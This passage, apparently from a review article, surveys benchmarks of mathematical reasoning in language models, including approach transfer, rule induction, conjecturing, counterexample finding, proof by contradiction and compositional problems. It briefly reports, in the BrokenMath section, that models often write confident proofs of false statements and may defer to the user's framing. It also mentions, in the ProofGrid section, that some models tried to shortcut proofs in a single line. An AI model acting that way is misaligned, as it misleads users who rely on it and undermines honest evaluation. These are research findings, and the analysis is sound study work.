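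- **Same approach.** A gambler with $3 bets $1 at a time on a fair coin until she has $10 or nothing. What is the probability that she reaches $10? Fair bets keep her expected money at $3, so if the probability is *p*, then 10*p* = 3 and *p* = 3/10.
- **Same topic.** Ten people each shake hands with exactly three others. How many handshakes are there? Counting three for each person gives 30, which counts every handshake twice, so there are 15.

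The gambler problem and the board problem have little in common on the surface, but both can be solved by finding something that stays constant and comparing its value at the start and the end.

Qwen3-4B-Base solved 28.8% of the problems in this target group before any extra training. Training on the same approach raised this to 50.8%, while training on the same topic lowered it to 22.9%. The 27.9-point difference between the two combines a 22.0-point gain from same-approach training and a 5.9-point loss from same-topic training.

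This contrast alone could mislead, because the probability problems might simply be better training material. Goudarzi and colleagues therefore made each of the four groups the target in turn. They write the accuracy on target τ after training on source σ as

A(σ → τ) = μ + u(σ) + v(τ) + w(σ, τ),

where μ is a baseline, *u* is the general quality of the source, *v* is how easy the target is, and *w* is how well that source suits that target. Both sources face the same target, so *v* cancels in each contrast. Over the four targets, every group serves once as the same-approach source and once as the same-topic source, so *u* cancels in the average.

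Suppose training on the gambler's group adds 10 points on any target. The contrast then rises by 10 when the target is combinatorics with invariants and falls by 10 when the target is probability with double counting, because the gambler's group is the same-topic source in that case. Qwen's four contrasts were 15.5, 6.3, 27.9 and 15.1, which average 16.2.

Goudarzi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 800 problems in number theory and geometry that use two other approaches, the pigeonhole principle and complements (counting the unwanted cases and subtracting them from the total). They trained five base models, which had not been trained to act as assistants, three times each with different random seeds. The table shows the average advantage of same-approach training in percentage points.

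| Model | Probability and combinatorics | Number theory and geometry |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16.2 | 15.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.5 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 10.2 | 14.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.1 | 12.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.2 | 13.0 |
| Average | 10.8 | 14.3 |

Same-approach training did better in all 40 comparisons, which covered five models and eight targets. In a smaller experiment with one seed, its advantage grew from 7.5 points with 150 examples to 11.4 with 450, almost entirely because same-approach training became more useful.

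The contrasts for individual targets varied widely, averaging about 16 points for the two invariant groups and 6 for the two double-counting groups. Invariants may transfer better, but the same difference would also appear if training on the invariant groups raised scores on any target by about 5 points more than training on the double-counting groups.

### What the models learned

Similar wording does not seem to explain the advantage. Goudarzi and colleagues compared the problem statements by their shared words and by their *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. On average, the same-topic problems were closer to the target on both measures. The difference was small for probability and combinatorics, where the closest same-topic problem had an average similarity of 0.739 and the closest same-approach problem 0.705. It was much larger for number theory and geometry,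 where the averages were 0.727 and 0.544. But the models also trained on worked solutions, and two solutions with the same approach may well share phrases and formulas even when the problems look different.

The results are good evidence that what a model learns from an approach carries over to another topic, but weaker evidence that the model recognises when the approach applies. Every problem in a target group has the same intended approach, and same-approach training uses only that approach. A model that had only learned to look for something that stays constant would do well on all the invariant problems without having to choose a method.

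The same habit would hurt the model after same-topic training, which gives it practice in the wrong approach. After such training, Qwen lost about 6 points on each of the four probability and combinatorics targets, and its score on geometry problems that need the pigeonhole principle fell from 65.5% to 36.7%. Method reuse would explain these losses, but so might general damage from the extra training, since even same-approach training lowered the geometry score slightly, to 61.8%. Final-answer grading cannot distinguish between these explanations.

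The selection process also made recognition easier. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote each problem and then solved it eight times without being told which approach to use. The problem stayed in the dataset only if three other models agreed on the approach label. This makes the labels more reliable than most, but it favours problems whose approach is fairly obvious, at least to a capable model. A problem like Duncker's, where most people miss the idea until someone points it out, would probably not have made it into the dataset.

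The models are also small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and all except Qwen solved fewer than 5% of the problems in each group before training. Part of their improvement may come from learning how to present an answer, although both kinds of training would teach that. All four approaches probably appear many times in a leading model's training data, so the study is better evidence about how to choose training data than about how well such a model finds analogies on its own.

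To test whether a model notices which approach a problem needs, the researchers could train it on both approaches and then mix the two kinds of problem in the test, including some that look like one kind but need the approach for the other. A hint on the problems it failed would then show, as it did for the students, whether the model could already use the method.

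## Can models find general rules, refute false ones and prove by contradiction?

In Pólya's account, a theorem usually starts as a guess from examples. The solver then states the guess precisely, looks for counterexamples, and tries to prove it if none turn up. Separate benchmarks now test each step in language models.

### Finding a rule

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason devised a test of induction in the ordinary sense of guessing a rule from cases. He told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and they tried to discover it by proposing other triples and hearing whether each one fitted. People tended to guess a rule such as "even numbers going up by two" and to propose triples that followed it, such as 8, 10, 12. These always fitted, because the actual rule was that the numbers increase. A triple that broke the guess, such as 1, 2, 3, would have shown that the rule was broader.

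A *positive test* is a case that should fit if the guess is right, and a *negative test* is one that should not. Klayman and Ha showed in 1987 that neither is always better. Only a negative test can refute a guess that is narrower than the rule, as in Wason's task, and only a positive test can refute one that is broader. Someone who guesses "increasing numbers" when the rule is "even numbers going up by two" will discover the mistake by proposing 1, 2, 3.

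*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) turns Wason's task into a game about categories, partly because the original very likely appears in models' training data. The player gets three items and has 20 turns to find the category they share. On each turn it either guesses the category or proposes three more items, stating the hypothesis it is testing. Another copy of the same model, the oracle, has the category and replies to the player. The starting items come from a much narrower category than the answer, so the player's early hypotheses are usually too narrow.

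In one game, GPT-5.2-Chat started with a thermoreceptor, a lateral line (an organ fish use to sense movement in water) and a third eye. The answer was "body part". The model first proposed three more unusual sense organs, a positive test that could only succeed. Its later tests varied the kind of sense organ, and it wrongly guessed "sensory organs or sensory receptors". Then it tried heart, kidney and lung, which its hypothesis excluded. The oracle accepted them, and the model guessed correctly on its seventh turn.

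The same model lost a game in which the answer was "artifact". By turn 14 the oracle had accepted many man-made things, including desks and gears, and had rejected "rock, tree, river". "Man-made objects" fitted all the evidence, but the model guessed "non-living things". That guess was consistent with the rejection, because the oracle judges three items together and the tree alone could have caused it to reject the set. To tell the two rules apart, the model needed to test three natural things that are not alive. It later proposed "sky, ocean, stone", but only to check a theory about syllables, and it never drew the right conclusion from the answer.

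Twelve models each played the same 100 games. GPT-5.2-Chat won 75% of them, GPT-OSS-120B 68% and GLM-5 58%. The best model without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, won 41%. Extended reasoning did not help the smallest models much, as GPT-5-Nano won only 12%.

Models that relied on positive tests generally did worse. Only 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were positive, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without extended reasoning. Bertolazzi and colleagues also estimated the relationship from all 1,200 games. Their estimates imply that a typical model wins about 71% of games in which a quarter of its tests are positive, and about 24% of games in which three-quarters are. Mistakes by the oracle made little difference.

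The categories may explain part of this relationship. Games about artifacts had the lowest success rates and the highest share of positive tests, and the estimate does not control for category. A player who cannot think of a broader category may also find it hard to think of a good negative test. Telling some players to use negative tests and leaving others alone would give better evidence of whether negative tests improve success.

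The strongest models also tended to propose rules about spelling or syllables in the games they lost. GPT-5.2-Chat did so in 92% of its losses. But a lost game always lasts 20 turns, while this model's wins took 5.6 on average, so its losses left far more turns for last-resort guesses.

### Why a rule that fits the examples may be wrong

*INDUCTION* (Batzoglou, 2026) gives models a fixed set of examples, whereas players in these games can ask for more evidence. It then checks whether the models' rules hold on new examples. Each problem describes several small "worlds" with at most a dozen objects. Objects may have either of two properties, *P* and *Q*, and may be linked by either of two relations, *R* and *S*. Some objects are labelled. The model has to write one logical formula that picks out exactly the labelled objects in every world, and a program checks the result.

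In one problem, the intended formula is

∀y (S(x, y) → ∃z (S(y, z) ∧ Q(z))).

If *S* means "follows" and *Q* means "is a doctor", the formula picks out each person *x* for whom everyone *x* follows also follows a doctor. Here is a small invented world with labels that obey this rule:

| Person | Follows | Doctor? | Labelled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Ben | No | Yes |
| Ben | Cara | No | No |
| Cara | Dan | Yes | No |
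| Dan | Ben | No | Yes |

Ann has a label because she follows only Ben, who follows Cara, a doctor. But the table also fits the rule that a person has a label if they are not a doctor and do not follow one. To tell the two rules apart, we need another world, such as one where Eve follows Finn, Finn follows Gus, Gus follows Eve, and none of them is a doctor. There, the intended rule labels nobody, while the other rule labels all three.

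On the real problem, GPT-5.4 found the intended 15-symbol formula. Grok4 answered, in effect, that *x* follows no doctor. This rule failed in two of the four worlds and would also wrongly label Cara in the invented world. GPT-5.2 wrote a 70-symbol formula that fitted every world by combining several unrelated conditions. On another problem, it used 370 symbols where 15 were enough.

Batzoglou generated five new worlds for each of 375 problems to test whether such formulas had captured the rule. The table gives the results as percentages. The last two columns cover only formulas that fitted all the original worlds, and show how often they were also right on a new one. "Short" means at most one symbol longer than the intended formula.

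| Model | Fits the original worlds | Fits, with at most 25 extra symbols | Short formulas, right on new worlds | Longer formulas, right on new worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok4 | 50.7 | 46.7 | 97.6 | 41.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 43.7 | 19.5 | 88.7 | 15.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.5 | 32.0 | 92.6 | 24.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 34.4 | 33.9 | 93.6 | 56.9 |

GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 look equally good in the first column, but GPT-5.2 much more often succeeded by listing many special cases. Such a list doesn't establish a general rule, just as checking that n² + n + 41 is prime for n = 0 to 39 doesn't prove that it is prime for every n.

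Short formulas do better partly because some of them exactly match the intended formula, which is right on every new world. Longer formulas might also do worse because they occur mainly on hard problems. To account for both, Batzoglou compared different models' answers to the same problem and excluded exact matches. Compact formulas were still right on 86.9% of new worlds, compared with 12.5% for bloated ones.

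Short formulas do not always generalize, however. In a second version of the task, a formula must fit some worlds exactly and fail to fit a few others. GPT-5.2 solved 82.5% of these problems, nearly twice its score on the first version. But even the short successful formulas from the ten best models were right on only 7% to 17% of new worlds, because many different rules satisfy the conditions. The higher score is therefore weaker evidence that the model found the rule.

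A compact formula does not show how the model found it, either. A general-purpose logic solver that searched through possible formulas for up to 30 minutes per problem solved 48.8% of the first version, and a solver tailored to these problems reached 65.9%. The models' errors are more revealing, and a common one was to replace a condition on *every* related object with a condition on *some* related object, which is easier to satisfy and to check.

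### Stating a conjecture before proving it

Many contest problems ask for a value, so a solver must guess the answer before it can write a precise statement to prove. If the problem asks which real numbers satisfy x² − 4x = 0, a proof checker such as Lean needs a complete claim, such as that the set of solutions equals {0, 4}. A proof that 0 is a solution would be correct but would not answer the question.

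Tests of formal proof often supply the answer to be proved, so they measure only the steps after finding it. In *Conjecturing*, Sivakumar, Borchert and colleagues (2025) tried to separate finding the answer from those later steps. Their ConjectureBench has 457 problems, mostly from the Putnam, an American university contest. They reworded problems that gave the answer away. For instance, "Show that there are at least 1991 red points" became a question about the minimum number of red points. If a statement contained no answer to remove, they asked the model to prove or disprove it.

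The model must translate each problem into Lean, without proving it. In the "seen" condition it receives the correct conclusion, and in the "unseen" condition it has to work out the conclusion itself. A language model then judges whether the translation contains the right conclusion in the right role.

GPT-4.1 succeeded on 78.8% of problems when it was given the conclusion and on 26.7% when it was not. DeepSeek-V3.1 fell from 80.3% to 30.6%. Both models failed on about a fifth of the problems even when given the conclusion, so their scores without it reflect more than the difficulty of finding it. The drop of about 50 points better measures the effect of withholding the conclusion. With ten attempts at each problem, GPT-4.1 found the withheld conclusion at least once on 61.3% of problems, which suggests that it could often find the conclusion but not reliably.

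Sivakumar and colleagues also asked models for the conclusion alone, as a short Lean expression. This ought to be easier than a full translation, yet GPT-4.1 scored only 3.3% and DeepSeek-V3.1 3.7%. The format is very probably the cause. Models often wrote definitions or auxiliary results instead of the answer, and the check accepted only expressions that Lean could immediately verify as equal to the reference. GPT-4.1 got none of the 114 "prove or disprove" problems right, although random guessing should get about half right. The comparison of seen and unseen problems is therefore more informative than this separate test of conjecturing.

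Both models are also old, and some of their answers used names that appear only in the benchmark's reference solutions, a sign of contamination.

### Refuting a claim

A false conjecture can look convincing until someone finds a counterexample. A counterexample is a *witness*, a concrete object that shows something exists, and a program can often check it.

*Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) introduces REFUTE, a benchmark built from 324 wrong programs that people had submitted to online programming contests. The model receives a problem and a wrong program, and has to produce an input on which the program fails. For example, a program meant to find the largest number in a list might start with 0 and replace it whenever it finds a larger number. This works on most lists, but for the list −3, −1 it returns 0 instead of −1. The errors in REFUTE are much harder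 to spot, and half of the programs had passed about 17 or more tests before failing.

OpenAI's o3-mini, the best of the five models, refuted 8.6% of the programs. Giving it a correct solution for comparison raised this only to 9.3%. Sinha and colleagues estimated from its contest rating that the model could solve 48.7% of the problems from scratch, and concluded that refuting a solution can be harder than finding one.

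However, the two tasks were not equally difficult. Sinha and colleagues gave priority to programs that had passed all the official tests until another contestant broke them, and removed 58 that random inputs could break. They dropped the easiest problems but otherwise made no comparable effort to choose hard ones. A fairer comparison would use wrong programs of every kind, including the model's own. The result does show that knowing a correct solution is not enough to find a subtle error in another program.

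Sinha and colleagues also told o3-mini to write a slow but simple solution and compare it with the wrong program on many random inputs. Its total score hardly changed, but it found counterexamples for a further 6% of the programs, which its other attempts had missed. Finding a counterexample seems to require an idea about the error in some cases and mainly testing many inputs in others. All five models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

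REFUTE tells the model that something is wrong, whereas the instructions in *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) imply that a false statement is true. *BrokenMath* used a language model to turn problems from contests held in 2025 into plausible falsehoods, which a former olympiad medallist checked and refined. One original problem asks for all functions with a certain property, and only the function that is always zero has it. The altered version asks the model to show that a nonzero function with the property exists.

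Of the ten models, GPT-5 offered supposed proofs of false statements least often, but still did so for 29.0% of the 504 statements. The rate was 37.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1. A language model classified the answers, and its labels matched human labels in 95% of a sample of 250.

A model might accept a false statement because it cannot detect the error or because it assumes the user is right. Petrov and colleagues compared problems whose original, true version a model could prove with problems whose original it could not. GPT-5 accepted 21.5% of the false statements in the first group and 47.7% in the second, so inability seems to explain a large part of its errors. But it still produced proofs of false versions of about a fifth of the theorems it could prove. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were almost the same, 42.4% and 43.2%, so its errors had little to do with whether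 it could prove the original.

Mathematicians usually do not know in advance whether a conjecture is true. A test that mixed true and false statements and asked the model to "prove or disprove" each one would be closer to their situation than either benchmark. Giving the model the same statements with only "prove" or only "disprove" would show how much the wording alone affects its answers.

### Proving by contradiction

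A conjecture that withstands attempts to refute it still needs a proof. In 2023 the benchmark PrOntoQA-OOD tested models on deduction rules one by one, using simple made-up facts. The models of the time could combine rules in new ways, but they needed a worked example to produce a proof by contradiction.

The 2026 benchmark ProofGrid, described in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, is much harder. One of its tasks has 300 problems in pure logic, in which the model has to derive a target formula from a given set. In each ordinary step of the proof, the model writes a new formula and cites at most five earlier ones, and a program checks that the new formula follows from them. The benchmark limits the number because some OpenAI models had tried to derive the target formula from all the premises in a single line. The model can also make temporary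 assumptions, which proofs by contradiction need.

Most of the problems come from sets of formulas that cannot all be true. The designers usually remove one formula and ask for a proof that it is false, given the rest. A natural approach is to assume the removed formula and derive a contradiction.

The Tseitin family, named after the logician Grigori Tseitin, hides an argument about odd and even numbers. Imagine a triangle with a switch on each side, called *x*, *y* and *z*, and these conditions at its three corners:

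- exactly one of *x* and *y* is on;
- *y* and *z* are both on or both off;
- *z* and *x* are both on or both off.

Any two of these conditions can hold together, but not all three. Each switch belongs to two corners, so adding up the number of switches that are on at each corner counts each one twice, and the total must be even. But the conditions require an odd number at one corner and even numbers at the other two, which makes the total odd.

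The parity argument isn't needed with three switches, because the last two conditions make *x* and *y* equal and the first makes them different. But 20 switches have more than a million possible settings, and the contradiction may appear only when the solver combines every condition. The parity argument is just as short for 20 switches, but the model has to find it itself, because it is given only a list of formulas that don't say what the letters stand for.

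The pigeonhole problems also have a hidden counting argument. In the smallest example, each of two pigeons rests at one of two places and then flies to the only hole. Two pigeons may not share a place or a hole. The pigeons must therefore rest at different places, but whichever place each one takes, both then fly to the same hole, so the conditions cannot all be met. With more pigeons, the number of cases grows quickly, while the counting argument again stays the same.

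Pebbling problems describe tasks that depend on one another. In the pyramid version, there are two ways to complete each task, and each task above the bottom row depends on the two below it. A pyramid of height 10 has 11 tasks in its bottom row, so there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 ways to complete that row, too many to check practically by hand. A solver can instead work upward, showing that each task gets done in one way or the other, whichever way the tasks below it were done. This takes one short lemma for each of the 55 tasks above the bottom row, and each lemma involves only three tasks.

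Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 72% of the 300 statements, GPT-5.2 53% and Grok-4 48%, after software had repaired small errors of notation. The families differed widely:

| Family | Number of problems | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pebbling | 40 | Most leading models solved nearly all; o3 68%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 55% |
| Pebbling pyramids | 10 | Most leading models solved nearly all; Grok-4 60% |
| De Bruijn formulas (statements linked in a cycle) | 15 | Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 100%, Grok-4 87%, Claude Opus 4.5 80%, GPT-5 53%, Gemini 3 Pro 20% |
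| Graph colouring with three colours | 70 | Below 50% for all but the eight best models |
| Pigeonhole, Tseitin and counting | 95 | Harder than the families above |
| Subset cardinality ("at least half" against "at most half") | 70 | Below 40% for every model |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall score means that it must have solved more than half of the 95 pigeonhole, Tseitin and counting problems, even if it solved every problem in the first four rows. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* is therefore too pessimistic about this model when it suggests that the kind of combinatorial reasoning in these hardest families remains unsolved.

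Pebbling and De Bruijn problems are among the easiest even though they tend to be among the largest, so problem size does not explain the differences. How much of the problem a solver has to consider at once seems to matter more. A pebbling proof can advance through small groups of formulas. In a Tseitin problem, every small group is consistent, and the contradiction comes from a total over the whole problem that does not appear in any single formula. Standard automatic provers have trouble with such problems for a similar reason, since they combine a few formulas at a time and may need extremely long proofs.

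Familiarity with the underlying problem probably matters too. In more than a dozen of the colouring problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised that the anonymous formulas described a graph. In one, it found four points that were all connected to one another, which meant three colours could not be enough, so it could ignore most of the formulas. Reconstructing the problem this way is impressive, but it depends on having learned about graph colouring. A model might score low on another family because it failed to recognise the hidden problem, even if it could easily have proved the result in its usual form.

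Many proofs failed because of elementary errors. GPT-5.2, for example, concluded A15 from "A16 or A15". The researchers took one invalid step from each logically faulty proof by nine leading models and asked the model that wrote the proof whether the step's conclusion followed. The models rejected all of these steps, and their correct counterexamples showed that they were not just answering "no" by default. They knew the rules but did not apply them consistently during a long proof. A failed proof by contradiction is therefore weak evidence that a model does not understand contradiction.

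### Choosing a form of proof or completing it

A successful proof by contradiction is also ambiguous evidence, because the question may have suggested the method. Most of ProofGrid's problems ask for a proof that some formula is false, which makes assuming the formula a natural first step. Similarly, "prove that this holds for every positive whole number *n*" suggests mathematical induction to anyone who has studied it. A model that follows such a suggestion and finishes the proof has shown that it can carry out the method, but it hardly had to choose the method itself.

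There is some evidence that models choose between forms of proof rather than arguing by contradiction whenever they could. On one of the simple pebbling problems, the automatic prover Vampire produced a proof by contradiction, while GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok-4 all wrote the same eight-step direct proof, working forward from one fact to the next. But this is a single problem, and following a chain of implications is an obvious thing to try.

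Designers could improve the test by using theorems with several natural proofs, stating them neutrally, and recording which form of proof the model uses. When the model fails, they could suggest a form, much as Gick and Holyoak told their students that a story might help. A model that succeeds only after the suggestion can complete the argument but did not find it unaided. If it still fails, it is probably making an error in carrying out the proof, such as a faulty step from *n* to *n* + 1.

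A proof by induction often depends on choosing the right statement to prove. In Pólya's example of the sums of cubes, the sharper claim is easier to prove than the vague one. A benchmark could give a model either version, just as ConjectureBench gives or withholds the conclusion. A model that proves only the sharper version can carry out the inductive step but has not shown that it can find a statement that makes the step possible.

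## Can models break problems into parts and combine known methods?

To solve a problem by decomposition, a solver must split it into parts, solve them and join the results. A wrong final answer does not show which step failed, but a designer can find out by doing some of the work for the model. The earlier problem of finding a hexagon's angle sum by cutting it into six triangles that meet at a point inside is an example.

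| The model receives | It still has to |
|---|---|
| The hexagon | Split, solve and join |
| The hexagon already cut into six triangles | Solve and join |
| The six triangles, with an angle sum of 180° each | Join: 6 × 180° − 360° = 720° |
| One triangle | Solve a part |

A model that fails only the first version did not find a way to split the problem. A model that fails the second version but passes the last two can solve a part and can combine results it is given, but cannot do both in one solution.

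### Predicting the score on a chain

Most benchmarks take the simpler approach of comparing a model's scores on separate steps with its score on the steps chained together. If the model succeeds at one step 90% of the time and at another 80% of the time, and the two are independent, it should complete the chain 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time. A score well below 72% suggests that the model has trouble combining the steps.

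A small shortfall is weak evidence that chaining itself causes failures, because failures on the two steps are not always independent. If a model fails one step 10% of the time and the other 20%, and these failures never coincide, the chain fails 30% of the time and the score is 70%. If they coincide as often as possible, the score is 80%. Only a score below 70% shows that chaining caused additional failures.

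Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, applied this test to grade-school word problems. Their benchmark, Compositional GSM, has 1,200 pairs of questions, and the answer to the first question in each pair, *X*, is a number in the second. In one pair, *X* is the number of female unicorns in the Scottish Highlands. A third of the 27 unicorns live there, and two thirds of those are female, so *X* = 6. In the second question, Peter's locker has a volume of *X* cubic inches, a quarter of Zack's, and Zack's is half the size of Timothy's. So Zack's is 24 cubic inches and Timothy's is 48.

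If *S*₁ and *S*₂ are a model's scores on the separate questions, the gap is

Δ = S(pairs) − S₁ × S₂.

Most 2024 models had a negative gap, and it was 2 to 12 times worse for cheap models than for expensive ones from the same family. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved over 80% of the MATH contest problems, which are much harder, but less than 60% of these pairs.

Hosseini and colleagues then looked for the cause. Contamination was unlikely, since most models did about as well on second questions with altered numbers as on the originals. Some models made more mistakes on the first question when a second one followed it, often by overlooking a word such as "each". Putting an unrelated question first did little to reduce accuracy on the second. But when the second question depended on the first, models often got it wrong even after answering the first correctly, so part of the difficulty was in using a result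 they had just found.

### Longer chains

*R-HORIZON* (2025) extends the test to longer chains and to models trained to reason at length. If the first answer is 6 and the second problem contains the number 20, the chained version replaces 20 with "the first answer plus 14". A chain counts as solved only if every answer is right.

The table compares some of the results, in per cent, with two simple predictions. The product assumes that failures are independent. The minimum is the lowest possible score if chaining did not affect performance on the individual problems, which would occur if no two failures fell in the same chain.

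| Model and problems | One problem | Chain length | Product | Minimum | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2024 | 93.7 | 5 | 72 | 69 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 92.3 | 5 | 67 | 62 | 29.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 87.3 | 5 | 51 | 37 | 24.6 |
| R1-Qwen-7B, MATH | 93.6 | 8 | 59 | 49 | 11.8 |

In three of the four cases, the score is far below the minimum, so chaining must have made the models worse at the individual problems. The exception is Qwen3 on the 2024 contest, whose problems may have been more familiar. Familiarity helps here because each chained problem keeps its original answer.

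Few of the errors came from calculating the link between two problems. Most were ordinary mistakes within a problem. The models also often stopped before the end, wrote most about the early problems, and seldom went back to check them. They therefore seem to struggle with staying accurate over a long solution rather than with understanding how the parts fit together.

Training can narrow the gap between accuracy on single problems and accuracy on chains of problems. After reinforcement learning on single problems, R1-Qwen-7B solved 95.6% of single MATH problems but only 8.4% of chains of eight. After training on chains of four, it solved 94.6% of single problems and 50.6% of chains of eight. Its accuracy on single problems hardly changed, so nearly all of the improvement came from handling chains better.

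*h1* (2025) argues that multiplying the success rates of the individual steps overestimates a model's accuracy on the whole problem, because the model can also lose track of its intermediate values. The paper therefore adds a second factor, the chance that the model keeps track of them. If each of five steps succeeds 99% of the time, multiplying the success rates predicts 95% accuracy. If the model also has a 5% chance of losing track at each step, the prediction falls to 74%.

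### Two skills in one question

Chained questions are already split into parts, and the model connects them by substituting one answer into the next question. Shah, Yu and colleagues wanted questions in which two skills interact. In *AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions* (2024), they used Didolkar and colleagues' method to list 114 skills from the MATH dataset, removed a few simple ones, and had models write questions that required a random pair of the remaining skills. People checked the results and reworded 130 of the 210 questions in the final benchmark, MATH².

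One model wrote a question asking for the smallest positive whole number *k* such that *k*³ − *k* is divisible by both 9 and 10 and the digits of *k* add up to a prime.

The expression *k*³ − *k* factors as (*k* − 1)*k*(*k* + 1). Only one of three consecutive numbers is a multiple of 3, so for the product to be divisible by 9, that number must be a multiple of 9. So *k* leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 8 when divided by 9. The sum of its digits leaves the same remainder, and the smallest prime that leaves one of these remainders is 17. The smallest number whose digits add up to 17 is 89, and 88 × 89 × 90 is divisible by 9 and 10, so the answer is 89. A solver could also test each *k* in turn, but the short solution depends on seeing that the two conditions restrict the same remainder.

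Shah and colleagues noticed that a model's score on MATH² was close to the square of its score on MATH.

| Model | MATH | Square | MATH² |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 85.5 | 73.1 | 76.2 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 60.1 | 60.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 72.7 | 52.9 | 63.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.9 | 48.8 | 42.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 22.7 | 5.1 | 5.2 |

They explain this with the same product. A model that applies skill *i* correctly with probability *sᵢ* should solve a question that needs skills *i* and *j* with probability *sᵢsⱼ*. Averaged over random pairs, this probability is about the square of the average *s*. On this reading, most models had no extra trouble combining two skills, unlike the models that fell short on Compositional GSM.

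The match may be partly a coincidence, though. Many MATH problems already need more than one skill. The human checkers also favoured questions that models had got wrong, and often made them harder, so different editing would have produced different scores. Shah and colleagues point out that three of the five reasoning models scored above the square, and they attribute this to reinforcement learning. But with 210 questions the standard error is about 3 points, so only R1-Distill-Llama-8B's 10.5-point lead is clearly more than noise.

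Some problems also have a second part that is easy to miss. *Exploring the Compositional Deficiency of Large Language Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) changes "find the solution of *x*² + *x* = 3" to "find the integer solution". There is none, because *x*² + *x* = *x*(*x* + 1) is even for every integer *x* and 3 is odd. The models of the time could solve quadratic equations and identify integers, but often did not combine the two skills unless prompted to. As with the unsolvable puzzles in RoR-Bench, these failures may instead reflect a tendency to treat problems as solvable.

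### OMEGA's three kinds of generalization

The benchmarks so far test models as they are, without controlling what they have learned. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, trained models on chosen methods and then tested them on problems that went beyond that training in one of three ways. They based the three on the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's types of creativity:

- *Exploratory* problems need the same method on a larger instance, such as counting rectangles in a 12-sided polygon after training on an 8-sided one.
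- *Compositional* problems need two methods that the model has practised separately.
- *Transformative* problems look like the training problems, but the familiar method fails or takes too long.

OMEGA has 40 problem generators (its appendix lists 41) in arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry, and logic and puzzles. Each fills in a template meant to require one strategy. Every template has five levels of complexity, but what the levels measure depends on the template. For polynomial equations it is the degree, from 3 to 7, and for most matrix problems it is the number of rows, from 3 to 9.

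In the exploratory experiments, Sun and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 problems from levels 1 and 2 of a template, then tested it on 100 new problems from those levels and 100 from level 3. For each of seven compositional settings, they trained on 500 problems per skill and tested the skills in combination. For each of seven transformative settings, they trained on problems that suit a standard method and tested on problems meant to defeat it. The compositional and transformative tests had only 20 to 50 problems per setting.

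In one compositional test, a model trained on greatest common divisors of whole numbers and on roots of polynomials must find the greatest common divisor of *x*⁵ + *x*³ − *x*² − 1 and *x*⁴ − 3*x*² − 4. The polynomials factorize as (*x*² + 1)(*x*³ − 1) and (*x*² + 1)(*x*² − 4), so the answer is *x*² + 1. A solver who knows that Euclid's algorithm also works for polynomials can find the answer without factorizing, and so does not need to combine the two skills.

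### From casework to subtraction

A transformative pair is about counting words. The training problem asks how many different five-letter words one can make from three *c*'s, two *a*'s and two *t*'s. The suggested method is casework on the number of *c*'s:

- With three *c*'s, the other two letters are *aa*, *at* or *tt*, which gives 10 + 20 + 10 = 40 words.
- With two *c*'s, the others are *aat* or *att*, which gives 30 + 30 = 60.
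- With one *c*, the others must be *aatt*, which gives 30.

The total is 130. There must be at least one *c*, because there are only four other letters.

The test problem asks for the number of words of length *n* that can be made from *n* − 1 copies each of *a*, *b* and *c*. Casework now needs more cases as *n* grows, so it is easier to count all possible words and subtract those that need too many copies of a letter. An unlimited supply of letters would give 3ⁿ words. Only the three words that repeat a single letter *n* times need too many copies, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

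Subtraction also solves the training problem. If the supply of each letter were unlimited, there would be 3⁵ = 243 words. Of these, 11 have too many *c*'s, 51 too many *a*'s and 51 too many *t*'s. No word breaks two limits at once, so 243 − 113 = 130 remain. A model may therefore have practised the "new" method in training. It could also solve the test problem without either method, by working out the answers for *n* = 2, 3 and 4 (6, 24 and 78) and guessing the pattern.

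### What the models did

Sun and colleagues first tested DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini, four leading models of early 2025, without further training. All four solved nearly all of the simplest problems, but their accuracy fell towards zero as complexity rose. Extra attempts had limited benefit. On problems about distributing letters among boxes, when one correct answer in 32 attempts was enough, the models solved close to 100% at low complexity but none at complexity level 6.

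The researchers then trained two small Qwen models with reinforcement learning. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The averages in the first row come from a summary, also called *OMEGA*, by one of the researchers (Dziri, 2025).

| Type of test | Problems like those in training | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory, average | Up 38 points | Up 19 points |
| Exploratory, logic-grid puzzles | From 30% to 91% | 83% after training |
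| Exploratory, geometry | Up 31 points | Up 8 points |
| Compositional | Polygon rotation from 13% to 69%, letter patterns from 6% to 16% | Mostly up less than 6 points; up 7.5 and 15 in two settings |
| Transformative | Up 56 points on matrix rank | Often 0% after training; up 10 points in one setting, down 30 in another |

The exploratory gains also did not extend to greatest common divisor problems at level 5. The model solved 3% of these before training and 3% after, whether it trained on levels 1 and 2 or on levels 1 to 4.

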